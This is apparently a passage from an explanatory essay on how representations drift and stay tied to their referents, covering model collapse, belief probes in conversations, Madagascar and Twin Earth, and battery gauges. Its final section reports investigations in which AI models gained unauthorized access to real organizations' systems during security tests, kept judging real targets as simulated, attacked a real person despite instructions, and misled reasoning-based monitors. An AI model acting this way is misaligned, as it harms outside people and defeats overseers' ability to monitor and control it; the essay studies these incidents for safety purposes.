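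The two programs can still communicate with each other, so their shared task reveals no error. The error appears when a person reads their English, or when someone connects one of them to a partner that uses ordinary English. Developers often limit this drift by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behavior, but the penalty also limits useful changes.

### Models trained on their own output

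Drift can also build up from one model to the next. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. In this effect, which they named model collapse, rare content disappears first, and later the output loses most of its variety.

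When models are trained on other models' output, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one stock record in 100 concerns a brass hinge, and a model learns this frequency exactly and generates 100 new records. The chance that none of them mentions the hinge is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new records gives the hinge a frequency of zero. Later generations can't recover it, even if the hinge is still on its shelf, because their training data no longer depends on whether it is there.

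Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the damage from training on generated data depends on throwing the old data away. Developers usually add generated text to what they already have. For a simple linear model, they proved that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, that error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation size. Their experiments with language and image models were consistent with this result. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues then argued that even a small fixed share of generated data can limit how much a model gains from more data.

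These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers mean different things by "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error need not grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues were concerned with error that stops shrinking. The original experiment is best read as a warning about one way of using generated data. Generated data can improve a model's accuracy if something outside the model checks it, as when developers keep only programs that run correctly.

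### Shifts within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its activations depend on everything in the conversation so far. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for factual answers keeps working as a conversation goes on. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the activations to tell factual answers from false ones. To keep the probe from detecting whichever answer the model was supposed to give, they included examples in which a user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers.

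They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness or made spiritual claims about chakras. At the end of these conversations, the probe still worked for general science questions. For questions about the conversation's topic, it reversed and scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

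This could mean that the model's beliefs changed, or that the direction in its activations came to represent something else. The direction may also have always represented something like "what the current speaker would assert" rather than truth, since the two coincide in ordinary use. Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play over a change in beliefs as the explanation. The switching during the argument supports them, because a model's beliefs are unlikely to change with every line of dialogue. But they tested few conversations and did not establish that the model's answers depend on these activations.

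The readings moved far less in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin and Aristotle, and probed claims that are false but that people of the time believed. On a scale where an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, came from training that makes a model broadly malicious, though the researchers measured it on different statements, about historical atrocities. When challenged, the model defended its false claims 14 percent of the time after the first kind of training, and more than half the time after the other two. These models thus seem able to play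 a part without changing their picture of the world, though some training changes both.

The two studies used different models, claims and ways of setting up the role, so it is unclear why role-play moved the probe's reading so much in one and so little in the other. A probe may also stop measuring what it was trained to measure. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to tell a model's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, then kept the probe fixed while a user replied. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose both when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when it changed to the right one. The reading seemed to track whether the model kept to an answer rather than whether the answer was true. This pattern did not recur on new questions for four other models, so it is a reason for caution about fixed probes but not a general rule.

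Other researchers measure drift by asking the model directly. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model is supposed to secretly choose one of several items and then answer questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the copy which item the model chose. The drift rate is the number of times the choice changes, divided by the number of turns. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects to this kind of measurement because the question adds new text, which changes the model's state. A different answer on a later turn also doesn't show drift, because the model may never have chosen an item and may make up an answer each time.

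### When a drifted use becomes a new meaning

Calling a change an error assumes that the old meaning still applies. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that it sometimes doesn't. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name secondhand and mistakenly applied it to the large island off the coast, and other people followed him. A traveler who calls the island Madagascar today is not mistaken, even though an unbroken chain of speakers leads back to people who used the name for the mainland.

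Evans concluded that a causal chain alone doesn't determine what a name refers to. On his view, a name generally refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. Cappelen and Dever's principle for machines is a version of this idea. At first, most of the information people associated with "Madagascar" presumably came from the mainland. As sailors mapped the island and brought back stories about it, the island became the main source. No single voyage caused this change, so the error need not have ended on a particular day.

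Philosophers have discussed a similar change inside one person's mind. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Suppose someone is moved there in her sleep and never finds out. On her first morning, she points at a glass and thinks "that's water", which is false. Tyler Burge argued that after she has lived there long enough, the same thought would be about the local liquid and would be true. Philosophers call this slow switching. Nothing feels different to her, so she can't tell by introspection when the change happened.

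Paul Boghossian pointed out that a gradual change in what a representation means can lead to reasoning errors that the reasoner cannot detect. Suppose the warehouse robot has a state G, which it learned from galvanized bolts. The company moves it to a second warehouse that stocks only stainless steel bolts, which look the same to its camera. On the first day, G misrepresents them as galvanized. After years of retraining and successful deliveries there, G plausibly means "stainless steel". But the robot still has a note from the first warehouse that G bolts must not go into sea water. It combines this note with a stock record that shelf 7 holds G bolts, and refuses an order from a boatyard. Both the note and the record are true, but the note is about galvanized bolts and the record is about stainless ones. The robot treats G as having the same content in both, and has no means of noticing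 the mistake.

On theories that tie content to a history of success, a state's meaning changes once the successes that keep it in place depend on the new thing. What people accept as a correction is another sign. If an engineer tells the staff that bolts recorded as galvanized aren't, and they change the records, the old standard still applies. If they answer that everyone here uses that code for stainless steel, it probably doesn't. Both tests leave a gray area, which seems right, because there was also one when the name "Madagascar" shifted from part of the African mainland to the island.

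For someone who maintains such a system, it matters more who still relies on the old meaning. The private English that works between the translation programs looks like a string of errors to an English reader. A company with this problem has to translate its old records or prevent the drift, because redefining the words doesn't help people who still rely on the old meaning.

### How a battery gauge stays accurate

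A laptop's battery gauge reads 84%. A chip in the battery calculated that number from its measurements and sent it to a program, which drew it on the screen. The owner wants to know how much charge the battery holds, and if all is well, it holds 84 percent of its full charge. The displayed number can fail to match the charge in many more ways than it can fail to match what the chip sent, because the link to the charge passes through more parts and depends on more conditions. Reference maintenance is the work a system does to keep a local state, such as the displayed number, tied to a distant thing, such as the charge, despite these possible failures.

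Many battery gauges work partly by adding up the current that flows out of the battery. Suppose a full battery holds 5,000 milliampere-hours, and the sensor reads the current 5 milliamperes too low. After 100 hours of use, the gauge has undercounted the outflow by 500 milliampere-hours, a tenth of the battery's capacity, so it reads 84% when the true figure is 74%. Each measurement was nearly right, but the errors all went the same way and accumulated. Resetting the gauge to 100% whenever the battery is full removes the accumulated error.

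The reset doesn't correct for aging. Suppose that after three years the battery holds only 4,000 milliampere-hours, but the gauge still divides by 5,000. After the laptop has used 800 milliampere-hours, the gauge reads 84%, but the true charge is 80%. After it has used 4,000, the gauge reads 20% and the laptop shuts down. To correct this, the gauge must also be calibrated at empty, for example by using the voltage or an occasional full discharge.

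The gauge stays accurate because these events give it information about the charge that doesn't depend on the faulty sum. A second thermometer would provide a similar independent check for the cold store. A clerk who opens bins provides one for a classifier, and original texts provide one for a model trained partly on generated texts. Comparing the drifting state only with itself, or with copies that have drifted in the same way, doesn't help.

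Corrections of this kind are also evidence of what a state is supposed to represent. The gauge's resets all move the reading toward the charge, rather than toward the voltage or yesterday's reading. An engineer who had never seen the manual could infer that the gauge is supposed to track charge. The same kind of evidence is available for systems that nobody designed, such as a mouse's brain. This evidence isn't always conclusive, because a mechanism can keep a state tied to the wrong thing. For example, regularly retraining a chatbot on users' ratings may keep its answers close to what the users believe, even after the facts have changed.

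### Models that treated real systems as simulated

During a long task, an AI agent may need to keep track of whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models therefore started with a false picture of their environment, which came from their testers. It is harder to determine why that picture lasted and whether it explains what the models did.

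The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning at about 1 percent of its steps. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked the copies directly but didn't ask the model during the run. Still, at 72 percent of the steps, the model described the output in its reasoning as part of the simulation.

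The model's picture of its situation also drifted over the run. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run up to many different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its most harmful plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. Later almost none did, although the evidence that the systems were real had kept growing. This resembles filter divergence, in which a filter gives new readings less and less weight. But a filter discounts all new readings equally, whereas the model interpreted signs of a real system as signs of an unusually elaborate simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and has withdrawn its earlier statement that the model acted as it did because it believed the targets were simulated.

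If the model's false picture had caused its behavior, correcting the picture should have changed the behavior. At one decision point, the model remarked that the target might be real in about 11 percent of replays, which rose to about 88 percent when signs of a real system were added. The rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. A single unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A reminder of which systems the test covered stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came last, but in only 40 percent when three more turns of the model's own work followed, so the correction needed to be repeated.

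Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident with the same model at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run with simulated responses. To the summary that served as the model's record of its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to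 attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

A false picture of the situation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may have represented the target correctly but made too little use of that in its planning, much as models shown a blue banana can register the color and still answer "yellow". Or the question itself may have prompted a correct judgment that wasn't active while the model worked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning that favors finishing the task, because every clearly invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect. The replays were also simulations, so a model that called them simulated was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation so often, but they don't think such awareness undermines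 their main findings about Mythos 5.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, a mistaken belief seems to have affected the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information about the situation is a promising safeguard for a model like this one, but it was not enough for Mythos 5.

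A model's false picture of its environment can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. A monitor needs some information that doesn't come through the model, such as a record of whether the test network is connected to the internet.
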